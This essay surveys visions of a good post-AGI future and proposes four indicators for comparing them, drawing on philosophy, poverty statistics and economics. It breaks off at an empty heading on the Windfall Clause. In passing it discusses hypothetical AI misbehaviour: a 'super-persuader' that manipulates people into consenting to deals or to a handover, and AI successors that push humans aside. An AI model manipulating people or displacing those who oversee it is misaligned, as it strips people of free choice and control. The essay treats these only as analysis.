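# Normative indicators for comparing visions of a good future with advanced AI

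## Visions of the future and what an indicator can say about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. A society that AGI has reshaped is usually called "post-AGI", and a vision is a description of such a society that its author presents as worth aiming for. Many people who build or study AGI have described one, and the heads of three large AI companies have each published one. According to the Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to fit a century of biological progress into a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI describes massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind foresees radical abundance and the end of all disease.

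Few people would object to any of that, which is part of the difficulty. Two people can both want "AI that benefits everyone" and have different societies in mind. One imagines a handful of companies that own the systems and pay heavy taxes, which the state uses to give every adult a monthly income. The other imagines publicly owned systems directed by elected bodies, with smaller payments and more say for citizens. Both societies might cure the same diseases, but they would have different owners and different rulers.

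The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who helped convene a July 2025 workshop on life after AGI, said there was still "basically no plan or positive vision out there", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. By the following year, enough had been written for a survey. Ben Norman's *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), which covers essays and proposals but not public opinion, treats AI companies' promises as a baseline that most other visions share. It argues that these promises leave the hard questions open, because status stays scarce however rich a society becomes and someone still has to decide who governs. Norman also doubts that a world in which AI cures cancer and changes little else would last, because someone would push further.

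### Five clusters of visions

Norman groups the literature into five "rough clusters". In the cluster on abundance that aligns incentives, AI creates so much wealth that fighting for a larger share is no longer worthwhile. AI agents represent people at low cost by finding partners, negotiating and enforcing deals, and defending resources costs less than seizing them. This assumes that people value each extra unit of wealth less the more they own, and that they care more about what they gain than about how they rank. Such bargaining can be efficient without being fair, and those who start with an advantage may use it to keep that advantage.

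Liberal pluralism starts from the rule that no person or superintelligent AI, however wise, may impose an idea of the good life on others. Political philosophers call the value behind this rule non-domination, which means freedom from another's unchecked power, even when that power isn't used. Communities live as they like within common rules, and the right to leave protects their members. But some body must be strong enough to guarantee that right against everyone, and people can't leave the reach of that body.

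Writers on waypoint futures hold that people today know too little about value to make permanent choices. They want to keep thinking and to avoid lock-in, a state in which a society's values or power structure can no longer be changed. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, calls such a waypoint "viatopia" and contrasts it with utopianism and piecemeal reform. Utopians have a poor record, since their perfect societies tend to look dreadful to their descendants. Piecemeal reformers solve the most urgent problem and then the next, which gives them no way to set priorities when huge problems arrive all at once. Norman objects that making the world safe enough for long reflection may itself require the large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to be about.

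Cosmic bargains are a bleaker vision, in which humanity accepts a bounded part of the universe, where it survives and flourishes, and its AI successors take the rest. Humans need some leverage to make the deal, such as present control over AI development, or a wish among AI systems to be known for keeping their word. If the AI is vastly more capable, though, people may just be accepting whatever it offers. And if they could understand its intentions well enough to trust the deal, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values.

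The last cluster is preference extrapolation, in which AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and acts on the result. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the AI looks for agreement across all of humanity and is meant to halt visibly where it finds none. In a decentralised version, each person has an AI agent, and the agents bargain. Nobody has a good way to check an extrapolation against what the person would have endorsed, or to tell whether an agent is representing its owner's wishes or slowly shaping them.

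Norman stresses that these visions are ingredients that can be combined. Liberal rules could govern a waypoint period, for instance, and abundance could underlie nearly any of the others. It therefore makes little sense to rank the five, though one can compare particular societies that combine them. Norman admits that the sample is narrow. Almost all of it comes from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy, with next to nothing from religious or non-Western thought. Norman leaves out "successionist" visions, in which humanity hands the future to AI, because people dispute whether they are positive at all. Other collections, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios, divide the field differently.

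### Destinations and processes

Norman's survey draws a further distinction that matters for measurement. Some visions name a destination, an end state that people either reach or miss. A cosmic bargain is one of these, since it fixes who gets which part of the universe. Others describe what Norman calls a generator, a process or set of conditions that should keep producing good results, whatever those turn out to be. Liberal pluralism, for example, sets rules about imposing on others and about leaving, but does not specify how people then live. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best end state, and that the ordinary liberal toolkit can do more for the far future than most writers on the subject suppose. Yudkowsky's extrapolation falls between the two types, because it would settle a great deal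 but he meant it as a starting procedure, not a final answer.

Visions that describe a destination are easier to score than visions that describe a process. If a vision specifies how a society divides its wealth, for example, an evaluator can assign it a value or at least a range, whereas a process is compatible with many values. Suppose someone scores liberal pluralism by counting how many distinct ways of life survive after a century, and the count is low. On Norman's account, a liberal pluralist has no complaint if people converged by free choice, but a serious one if competitive pressure left them no alternative. The count is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure whether people could have lived otherwise, and statistics contain little evidence of options that nobody used.

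The two kinds of vision also differ on which direction of an indicator is better. People who are sure of their destination will close off other options to secure it, while defenders of a process count that as failure. A higher score on a measure of how easily a society can change course is therefore clearly better to defenders of a process, but people with a fixed destination may not see either direction as better.

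It helps to score the conditions for a good future instead of the results. John Rawls used "primary goods" to mean the things that rational people want whatever else they want. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill proposes an equivalent for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions for steering well, such as open options and collective debate in which better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional, but one could imagine checking a society against it, which is not true of "flourishing".

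Most authors are even vaguer about the place of humans. Norman notes that in many visions it is unclear whether humans still make the important decisions, live as protected beneficiaries in a world run by smarter systems, or disappear into something else. The answer may decide which future some readers want, but authors tend to treat it as a detail for later. A related question is whether AI systems have moral standing of their own, which most visions avoid or answer only implicitly.

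Norman lists ranking the visions as future work, but warns that people disagree about the metric itself, so ranking involves making one's metric explicit and defending it as much as producing an order. Some disputes are also about facts. Even if two people agree on what a good life is, the one who mainly fears catastrophic misuse of AI will accept more concentrated power than the one who mainly fears lock-in, who will want power spread out. Measurement cannot settle which danger is greater, but it can show them that they agree on how concentrated power is in a given vision and disagree about whether the concentration is worth it.

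### From a value to a number

Social scientists have worked on turning values into numbers since the 1960s. Noll (2004) thinks that Raymond Bauer probably invented the term "social indicators", by which Bauer meant statistics and other evidence of where a society stands and is heading with respect to its values and goals. The economist Mancur Olson, whom *Social Indicators* quotes, defined one in 1969 as a "statistic of direct normative interest" and said it always measures welfare directly. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator more loosely, as a stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. This definition fits the present subject better, since nobody can measure freedom directly.

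A criterion is a value by which one judges, such as that nobody should go without basic necessities. An indicator is an observable quantity that stands for the criterion, such as the number of people who live below a poverty line. This indicator is normative because a lower number is better. Operationalising it means stating exactly what one observes, in what unit and by what rule, so that two people would record the same number.

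The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) gives the rule for the best-known poverty line. The Bank took the 23 countries that counted as low-income when they last set a national poverty line. It converted each line into international dollars, which adjust for differences in what money buys in each country, and picked the median, which was Burkina Faso's at $3.04 a day. It then rounded this to the nearest ten cents, giving $3.00. Anyone who lives on less than that a day, in 2021 prices, counts as extremely poor, and the Bank uses household surveys to count them.

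Using its old poverty line of $2.15 a day, the World Bank estimated that 713 million people were extremely poor in 2022. With a new line, new price data and new surveys, its estimate for the same year was 838 million. Our World in Data explains that the estimate rose because the threshold had risen, not because the world had become poorer; the new data even showed higher incomes among the poorest than the old data had. India's figures changed because its survey questions changed. Interviewers used to ask about all spending over the past 30 days, but now they ask about perishable food over 7 days, a few rare purchases over a year and everything else over 30 days. People report more consumption this way, so fewer of them fall below any given line.

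A precise rule makes a number repeatable, but the number may still not measure what it is meant to. Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator captures the concept it is named after. The $3.00 line's validity in this sense is open to doubt. A family on $3.10 a day has not escaped poverty in any ordinary sense, and income leaves out much of what being poor involves. The World Bank also publishes a multidimensional poverty measure, and it advises using a country's own poverty line when studying that country alone.

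Definitions can fail from the other side as well. In a footnote, Forethought's essay defines viatopia exactly. Let V* be the value of a best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society S is a viatopia if the expected value of the future, given S, is at least half of V*:

E[V | S] ≥ 0.5 × V*

The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. The formula defines the concept but includes no method for observing whether a society meets it, so two careful people could accept the definition and still disagree completely about a particular society.

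### The four measures

There is no agreed set of indicators for comparing visions, so the four below are proposals. They track the points on which the visions differ, and each represents a value, such as fairness or freedom, with its own philosophical defence.

Ownership concentration measures the extent to which a few holders own the assets that produce AI (chips, models, company shares), for example as the percentage that the ten largest owners hold.

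The distribution of the AI surplus measures who gets the gains from AI and how much they get. The surplus is the extra value that exists because of AI, whether it reaches people as profit, wages, taxes, lower prices or free services.

Human-AI relations cover who has authority, who depends on whom, whether people and AI systems keep each other company, and what moral standing each has. This measure looks least like a statistic and would probably require a set of ratings.

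Self-determination is the extent to which people still set their own course and can change it. It includes both a person's control over their own life and a people's collective control over its institutions.

Several measures are useful because a society can score high on one and low on another. In the first of the two societies imagined at the start, which has taxed companies and monthly incomes, ownership is highly concentrated but the surplus is spread widely. In the second, ownership and control are both broad but the payments are smaller. Combining the four measures into a single index would hide the choice the two people disagree about.

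### Level, share and trend

Each of these quantities can be expressed as a level (the absolute amount), a share (the amount as a part of some whole), or a trend (how the level or share changes over time). According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, 811 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2026 (the level), or one in ten (the share). The trend is a fall from about 2.3 billion people in 1990, which has slowed markedly over the last decade. The United Nations' *No poverty* page gives 826 million for 2026, so estimates can differ even when the poverty line is published.

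Level and share can move in opposite directions, so the choice between them can determine whether poverty appears to have risen or fallen. On the higher line of $8.30 a day, which is typical of upper-middle-income countries, the World Bank counts 3.7 billion poor people in 1990 and 3.8 billion in 2022. World population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8 billion over the same period, so the share of people who were poor fell from roughly 70 percent to under 50 percent.

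Trends are the most robust of the three when the rule changes, but they can still change. The Bank says that revisions mostly shift a whole series up or down. However, the 2025 revision raised the extreme poverty rate by 6 percentage points for 1990 and by only 1.5 for 2022, so the rate still fell over the period, but faster than previously estimated. The estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 to 1.5 billion.

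Some disagreements between visions depend on whether people are thinking of the level of a good or the share of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI yields 100 units of surplus today, of which ordinary households get 60, and 1,000 units later, of which they get 200. Their level has more than tripled, while their share has dropped from 60 percent to 20. Anyone who accepts the abundance cluster's assumption that people care about absolute gains will call this a triumph. According to Forethought's essay, the engineer Eric Drexler argues along these lines that, for most people, making sure abundance happens at all matters much more than getting a larger share of it. Anyone who thinks that wealth buys power will focus on the 80 percent that went elsewhere. An indicator based on either the level or the share therefore favors one of these views, even if its definition doesn't state which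 it uses.

### Measuring today and rating an imagined society

The World Bank measures poverty by surveying real households, but an imagined society has no households to survey. Researchers can instead record what the author stipulates, use a model to calculate other values from those stipulations, or ask several readers to rate the description and check whether they agree. The result is always an estimate of what the value would be if the society were as described. Often the correct entry is "not stated", which must be kept distinct from zero. For example, if a description omits who owns the AI, that does not mean nobody owns it.

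Some indicators also stop being informative when applied to visions of the future. Most of the visions that Norman surveys assume material abundance, so the $3.00 line, which distinguishes well between countries today, would put nearly all of them at zero. One could raise the line, as countries do when they grow richer, but the results would no longer be comparable with the present. The labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, has a similar problem in a society where hardly anyone works, because it is close to zero whether people live well on dividends or depend on a single donor.

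In other cases, an indicator still gives a plausible reading but no longer measures the concept it was chosen for. Norman points out that someone could engineer digital minds never to want to leave a community, however badly their lives were going. Few would leave, so the community might look contented.

The trend is the hardest form to recover. Current measurements can supply its starting value, and a vision supplies at best the final one. Most authors say little about the years between, when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions to manage it do not yet exist and it is unsettled who will hold power. Norman expects most of the bad outcomes to occur in those years.

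## Philosophical arguments: which values the four measures stand for

A measure can matter for different reasons. Pain matters in itself. High blood pressure matters because it causes strokes, and lowering it prevents some of them. A fever is often just a warning sign, and cooling the patient does little to treat the infection.

Philosophers disagree about which of these descriptions fits each of the four measures, and the answer affects how to compare visions. Someone who values self-determination in itself will count its loss against a society even if everyone there is content, while someone who values it for its results will accept any substitute that produces them. Anyone who uses a measure as a warning sign has to check that it is still linked to the problem it is meant to signal, because AGI may change that link. A country where most adults have no job is usually in trouble today, but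 it might not be if machines did the work.

### Ownership concentration

When people worry that a few companies own most of the world's AI chips, they are almost always worried about the power this gives the companies rather than the ownership itself. They disagree about whether such power is objectionable when the companies use it well.

Part of this disagreement is about what freedom is. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes three kinds, according to the blog emptywheel's summary of one of her book chapters. A person has negative freedom if nobody interferes with her actions, and positive freedom if she has a rich set of opportunities within reach. Republican freedom is non-domination, the value behind liberal pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates republican freedom especially with Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit.

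The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with the eighteenth-century American colonists. They may have paid only a penny in tax to London, but a government with the power to take that penny could also take their last one, so the colonists were subjects even if the British were kind masters.

Suppose one company owns the AI systems that run a country's hospitals, farms and power stations, and pays every citizen a generous dividend. On Pettit's view the citizens are unfree, because the company could stop paying and nobody could make it resume. On the rival view only what people end up with matters, and these citizens are healthy and rich.

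Someone who holds the rival view can accept part of Pettit's complaint. Citizens who depend on the company will probably flatter it and keep their criticisms to themselves, and the rival view can count this as a harm. The company may also change hands, so there is some risk of abuse later. The two sides still disagree about cases in which that risk is tiny. If only outcomes count, the arrangement is nearly harmless in such cases. Republicans still object, because they want people to be safe from arbitrary power both in the actual situation and in others that could easily have arisen. Critics find this standard too demanding, since any person's neighbours could in principle gang up on him, and no constitution rules that out completely.

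On either view, concentration differs from domination. A single owner who answers to courts, regulators and customers who can go elsewhere may dominate people less than fifty owners who answer to nobody. The percentage held by the ten largest owners therefore stands for a likely cause of domination, and an evaluator also needs to know who can overrule those owners. For people who care only about outcomes, the percentage is a warning sign, and its usefulness depends on how strongly concentrated ownership is linked to actual harm.

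AI may strengthen that link. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) points out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the wider elite or the public. Rulers have usually needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate.

Bostrom and colleagues also offer an argument from self-interest. They suggest that most people would rather have guaranteed power over one life, their own, than a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none. Both options give the same amount of power on average, so this preference means that extra power is worth less and less to a typical person. People who don't yet know who will end up with the most power therefore have a reason to want it spread widely, even if they don't care about fairness.

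### The distribution of the surplus

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people have less than others. Prioritarians, whose view Derek Parfit set out in the 1990s, think a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they don't object to inequality in itself. Sufficientarians, following Harry Frankfurt, think what matters is whether everyone has enough.

Suppose a society has three members and three ways to divide its income, measured in thousands of dollars a year. An income of 15 is enough for a decent life.

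| Distribution | Incomes | Total | Gap between richest and poorest | Sum of square roots | People below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0 | 9.49 | 3 |
| Moderate | 14, 14, 28 | 56 | 14 | 12.77 | 2 |
| Steep | 2, 20, 40 | 62 | 38 | 12.21 | 1 |

Adding up the square roots of people's incomes is a simple way to give priority to the worse off. Raising one income from 1 to 4 adds as much to the sum as raising another from 9 to 16, although the second increase is more than twice as large.

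An egalitarian prefers the flat distribution, and a prioritarian who uses this sum prefers the moderate one. A sufficientarian who counts the people below 15 prefers the steep one, and so does anyone who just adds up the incomes. They could disagree about which society is best even if they agreed on every number in the table.

The rankings also depend on the exact rule used. A prioritarian who looks only at the poorest person also puts the moderate distribution first, but then prefers the flat one to the steep one, because 10 is more than 2. A sufficientarian who adds up how far each person falls short of 15, instead of counting the people below it, gets 15 for the flat distribution, 2 for the moderate one and 13 for the steep one, and so switches to the moderate one. Taking money from the poorest person and giving it to someone just below the line can improve the headcount. This well-known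 flaw also affects the World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty.

The usual objection to equality is that it can favour making people worse off for no one's benefit. A move from the moderate distribution to the flat one leaves all three people poorer, yet an egalitarian has to call it an improvement in one respect. Many egalitarians accept this but say the move is still worse overall. Others say that large gaps are bad because of their effects, since a person with twice the income of everyone else can buy influence. On this view, the share of the surplus matters as a means, for much the same reasons as ownership.

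Some egalitarians also care about how a gap arose. Luck egalitarians, as Richard Arneson describes them in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), want to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring about, but accept inequalities that come from voluntary choices or faulty conduct. AGI would make this view more demanding. If hardly anyone works, incomes will depend largely on what people owned or where they lived when machines took over the work, and people don't choose the country they are born in.

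Abundance makes some of these disputes easier to settle. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how rich the world would have to be for 5 percent of its output to pay every person $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people this would cost about $300 trillion, so world output would have to reach roughly $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. In a world that rich, it matters much more whether the owners of the wealth share something or nothing than whether they share 1 percent or 10 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call the ideal of sharing at least a little "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. The aim is to minimise the probability that the owners share nothing, rather than to maximise their expected generosity.

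A sufficientarian might be satisfied with such a guarantee, but an egalitarian would object if everyone had $40,000 and a few families owned the rest of the solar system. To assess how a vision of abundance distributes its surplus, an evaluator therefore needs both the minimum that people receive and the share that goes to the top. The evaluator should also record whether the minimum is a legal right or a gift that the donors can withdraw.

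Bostrom and colleagues add a reason for sharing that doesn't depend on any of these principles. If superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, everyone bears the risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Fairness then requires that she get a share of the benefits if things go well. Because this share is compensation for a risk, the rich have a claim to one as well as the poor.

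### Human-AI relations and moral standing

In the 1999 essay "What Is the Point of Equality?", Anderson argued that debates about who gets what had neglected the political aims of equality, and that egalitarians should try to end oppression and build a society whose members treat each other as equals. Philosophers call this ideal relational equality. On this view, money matters mainly because people without it find it hard to stand as equals with others.

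An essay from the Social Science Research Council divides this kind of inequality into three dimensions: power, esteem and standing. A person has high standing if others take that person's interests into account when deliberating. The same groups usually rank highest in all three, but not always. Under the old law of coverture, a woman who married into wealth could be held in higher esteem than workers and still be powerless against her husband.

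The three dimensions can also occur separately in relations between people and AI systems. A system that decides on loans has power over applicants who may have no respect for it. A companion chatbot may have its user's deep affection but no formal authority. A single rating for "good relations" would hide these differences, so an evaluator would need to rate each dimension separately.

Relational egalitarians value equal relations between people for their own sake. A person's relation to an AI system can matter in the same way only if the AI has moral standing, meaning its interests count for its own sake. If it has none, the relation matters only through its effects on people. An AI nurse that never tires of a patient is then good or bad depending on how the patient fares, who controls the nurse, and whether the patient's family still visits.

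Extreme differences in ability create a problem for Anderson's view. In notes for a Pomona College course, the lecturer asks what society owes to people who can't live as social equals even with health care, such as some people with a terminal illness. The lecturer suggests that we have humanitarian reasons to care for them that have nothing to do with equality. If AI systems become far more capable than anyone alive, all of humanity could be in that position. People could then ask only for kindness and, like the American colonists, would depend on masters who might or might not be kind.

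One can reply that equal standing does not require equal ability. Citizens differ greatly in intelligence, but the law gives each of them one vote. By this reasoning, a vision does well if its rules give people claims that AI systems and their owners must honour, however large the gap in ability becomes.

If AI systems do have moral standing, it is no longer obvious whether a higher score on the measure is better. If every AI in a vision obeys its owner instantly and can never leave, a reader who thinks AI systems are tools will see secure human control, while one who thinks they are persons will see slavery. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computation that is wrong because of what happens inside it, such as creating and mistreating a sentient mind. They think people could easily overlook such a wrong. A digital mind may run inside a processor with no face or voice to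 show distress, and developers already create large numbers of agents during training. Digital minds are also easy to copy, so most of the minds that ever exist may be digital.

This does not mean AI systems should get whatever humans get. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be possible to design an AI that has human-level intelligence but no interest in avoiding treatment that would exploit a human. How an AI should be treated would depend on what kind of mind it has, and there could be a great many kinds.

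Moral standing would affect the other measures as well. A minimum income "for everyone" means something different if "everyone" includes a trillion digital minds. Voting is even harder if digital citizens each have one vote and can copy themselves. A citizen that doubles its numbers twenty times will outvote a million humans. Bostrom and colleagues set out three unattractive options: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One version of unequal voting would have voters split their vote with any new being they create, so that a family line never gains influence by growing.

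Nobody knows whether AI systems will have moral standing, and there is no agreed test for it. An evaluator can therefore score human-AI relations twice, once assuming that the AI systems in a vision have moral standing and once assuming that they don't. Some visions will score about the same both times. If the scores are far apart, the vision's appeal depends on whether its AI systems have moral standing, which its author may never have discussed.

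### Individual and collective self-determination

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, according to which people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties to others). They define autonomy as acting willingly, in ways one endorses. It doesn't require independence, since a person can willingly follow a doctor's advice. Researchers usually measure autonomy with questionnaires.

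The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum start from people's options instead of their experience. They define a capability as something a person is really able to do or be. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes taking part in political choices and having some control over one's material surroundings.

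These two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same life. People who have few options often learn to want little, and they may then report that they are living just as they choose. Advanced AI could make this worse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into accepting almost any deal. Its victims might feel fully autonomous and say so on a questionnaire. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that consent alone could no longer make a deal acceptable, and that it should perhaps count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. For visions with very persuasive AI, a measure of individual self-determination should therefore include people's options and protection, as well as how free they feel.

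Collective self-determination usually supports individual freedom, but the two can conflict. Suppose a town votes by 6,000 to 4,000, after a fair debate, to keep AI doctors out, because most residents want to preserve their clinic and its jobs. One of the 4,000 has a rare illness that an AI system could treat. The town has governed itself, but its decision takes away the choice that matters most to her.

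Now suppose a court overturns the ban. The woman gets her treatment, and other residents also switch because the AI is cheaper, until the clinic closes. Everyone has chosen freely, but the town has lost something a majority voted to keep. An evaluator who averaged individual and collective self-determination into one score might rate the two outcomes the same. A right to move to another town would reduce the conflict, though it would not help much if the woman were too ill to move or if every town had made the same decision.

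Whether collective self-rule matters in itself becomes a more pressing question as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues list several reasons to value political participation: it brings more information into decisions, it ensures that decisions reflect many people's interests, it may make decisions seem legitimate, and some people value it for its own sake. A superintelligent AI might undermine the first two reasons if it knew more than all the voters together and could predict their preferences without asking them. Participation might still be valuable in itself, or it might seem "quaint and perverse" if voters only made things worse.

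That conclusion depends on the AI doing what people want. Voters who can't check this have a practical reason to keep the power to overrule the AI, even if they would rarely use that power well. Democracy would stop being useful as insurance only if people could verify the AI's intentions, and even then some would want to go on governing themselves.

### Judging directions without fixing an end state

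People therefore rank the same futures differently. Bostrom and colleagues try to make progress without settling who is right. They call their approach a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political position someone might hold today, and the arrow shows which way the arrival of superintelligent AI should move someone who holds it.

Let X be the weight that someone now gives to a goal, such as economic equality, and let Y be the circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The approach is to find a function f such that f_Y(X) is the weight the person should adopt in those circumstances. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If a socialist gives equality a weight of 8 out of 10, a libertarian gives it 2, and f adds 1, their new weights are 9 and 3. They disagree as much as before, but both should favour more sharing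 than they otherwise would. The function can also be more complicated, for example if some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others become more important. If every ideology had its own unrelated reaction, f would be just a lookup table, and the method would be useless.

Bostrom and colleagues think there are real patterns, and they derive twelve desiderata (desirable qualities) in four groups. They assume the prospect of superintelligence and do not claim that the list is complete. The last column of the table relates each group to the four measures.

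| Group | Desiderata | Related measures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress; AI safety; drastic stabilising measures if nothing else would avert catastrophe; little turbulence | None directly |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; epsilon-magnanimity; continuity, so that wealth and power don't shift too abruptly | Ownership concentration; distribution of the surplus |
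| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings | Human-AI relations; collective self-determination |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; the capacity to decide quickly; norms that can adapt | Collective self-determination |

As the first row shows, none of the four measures covers how likely a society is to survive or how much it produces. A vision could have broad ownership, fair shares, good relations and thriving democracy but also a high risk of extinction, so an evaluator would have to report that risk alongside the four measures.

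The arrows in the vector field can also conflict. Stabilising the world in an emergency may require intensive global surveillance or what Bostrom and colleagues call a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. Either would concentrate power enormously, but the desideratum of continuity calls for avoiding unnecessary concentration. Quick decisions also leave less time for public debate. The vector field gives a direction for each consideration but no rate for trading one against another.

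Viatopia, MacAskill's waypoint society, also leaves the destination open. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. One proposal for such a state is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good life is. MacAskill has promoted this idea with the philosopher Toby Ord.

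Viatopia gives a reason to measure whether options stay open, which the best-known indicators of progress don't measure. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes, among other things, preventing autocracy after AGI, delaying decisions about who governs space, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. An evaluator could check a vision for each of these by asking whether its main institutions have an expiry date, what majority it takes to change them, and whether anyone can remove the people or AI systems in charge.

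More openness is not always better, however. MacAskill's list of conditions also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that keep options open. If voters can easily amend a constitution, for example, they can easily abolish voting. It would make sense to rate ordinary policies for how easily people can change them, and the basic rules that protect future choices for how well they resist capture.

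Some writers are more willing to defend the word "utopia". In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay published by Google DeepMind's institute, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and proposes a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. Some earlier Jewish and Christian thinkers also combined humility with hope. They hoped for an ideal society but held that only God knows what it looks like, so trying to force one into existence was foolish and dangerous. For measurement, humility is a reason to prefer indicators that show whether things are improving over indicators that show the distance to a perfect score.

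### Objections

A strict utilitarian could argue that all four measures are a distraction because what matters is the total welfare a future contains. MacAskill (2025) illustrates this reasoning in *Better Futures*, although his argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 10 percent of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 2 percent of that value (20 percent of 10 percent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent of 90 percent), or 36 times as much. These calculations use one scale and leave out ownership and self-rule.

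Nobody can observe the value of the whole future, so a utilitarian needs substitutes that can be measured. MacAskill's promising areas include reducing the risk that a few humans concentrate power, improving the decisions that shape the world after AGI, and settling the rights of digital beings. These are close to three of the four measures. A utilitarian can therefore use the measures as means to welfare or as warning signs, and drop any that stop predicting welfare. MacAskill also sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just process. Anyone who thinks it does has another reason to keep all four measures.

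A second complaint is that the measures favour liberal societies. Non-domination and individual autonomy have a largely Western history. A devout community might see obedience as a virtue and hierarchy as part of the natural order, and it would score poorly for living by those beliefs.

The complaint is partly right. Such a community gets credit under collective self-determination for governing itself by its own standards, and a guaranteed minimum income appeals to people of many traditions. Bostrom and colleagues also note that nearly all states have ratified the main human rights covenants, although China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. But ratification is weak evidence of shared values, and treating more individual autonomy as the better direction is still a liberal choice. An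 evaluator can at most record the measured values first and apply the directions separately, so that readers who reject a direction can reverse it and see what changes.

People who would welcome AI successors have a more fundamental objection. They doubt that humans are the right population to measure, because they think a future without humans could be excellent if the minds that replaced them were wiser or happier. Some people who don't advocate succession accept part of this view. MacAskill, for example, allows in a footnote that society could perhaps reach a near-best future if AI systems ran it, provided that they converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it.

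The measures could be rewritten for a society of AI successors, to track whether a few systems own everything, whether the rest have enough, and whether they can change the rules they live under. This makes sense only if those systems have moral standing. If they have no experiences or interests of their own, nobody benefits from the successor society, however efficiently it runs. People who welcome succession for the sake of the successors' welfare are therefore assuming that AI systems have moral standing, which no indicator can establish.

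How the handover happens also matters. A population that freely chose to have no more children and leave the world to its AI systems would differ from one that those systems had pushed aside, because the first would have ended its self-determination by its own choice. But a super-persuader could make the second case look like the first, so a vote in favour would be poor evidence of a free choice unless the voters were protected from that kind of influence.

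## Economic models: how ownership decides who gets the gains

Concentrated ownership of AI gives the owners power, and it may also let them take most of the income. Whether it does depends on what people earn from owning machines and on what happens to wages once machines can do nearly all work. Economists study this with models, and one or two assumptions often account for most of their disagreement about AGI.

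### What counts as AI surplus

The AI surplus is the value people get with AI minus the value they would have got without it. Nobody can observe the world without AI, so the surplus is always an estimate, and writers often use a narrower measure instead. An invented example separates the four amounts people most often mean by the term.

Each year 1,000 people in a region pay a lawyer $300 for a will. Then a company offers equally good AI-written wills for $50 each. Each will costs the company $10 to produce, and 3,000 people buy one.

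The 2,000 extra wills are worth $600,000 at the old price but only $100,000 at the new one, and total spending on wills falls from $300,000 to $150,000. The extra profit is $120,000 ($40 on each of the 3,000 wills), which goes to the company's shareholders. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The 1,000 original customers save $250 each. If the most that the 2,000 new customers would have paid ranges evenly from $50 to $300, they gain $125 each on average, so consumers as a group gain $500,000. This example has no windfall profit, which means profit above some very high threshold.

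The lawyers lose $300,000 in fees. If they find other work that pays as well, the total surplus is $620,000, and shareholders get about a fifth of it. If they find no work, the surplus is only $320,000. Profit measures neither the customers' gain nor the lawyers' loss.

Profit was also a poor guide to the surplus from earlier technologies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that most of the growth from railways went to people who could now trade goods more cheaply, rather than to the railways' engineers or owners. Evaluators comparing visions should therefore count the whole surplus and record how much arrives as income and how much as cheaper goods. A vision with very low prices and one with generous dividends may leave households equally well off.

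Economists also divide profit into a normal return, which is the minimum investors require to take on a project with a given level of risk, and rent, which is anything above that. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, rely on this distinction because a government can tax rent without discouraging investment, whereas a tax on the normal return leads investors to build fewer machines. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a company with a very high return may just have taken a large risk that paid off.

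### The Windfall Clause

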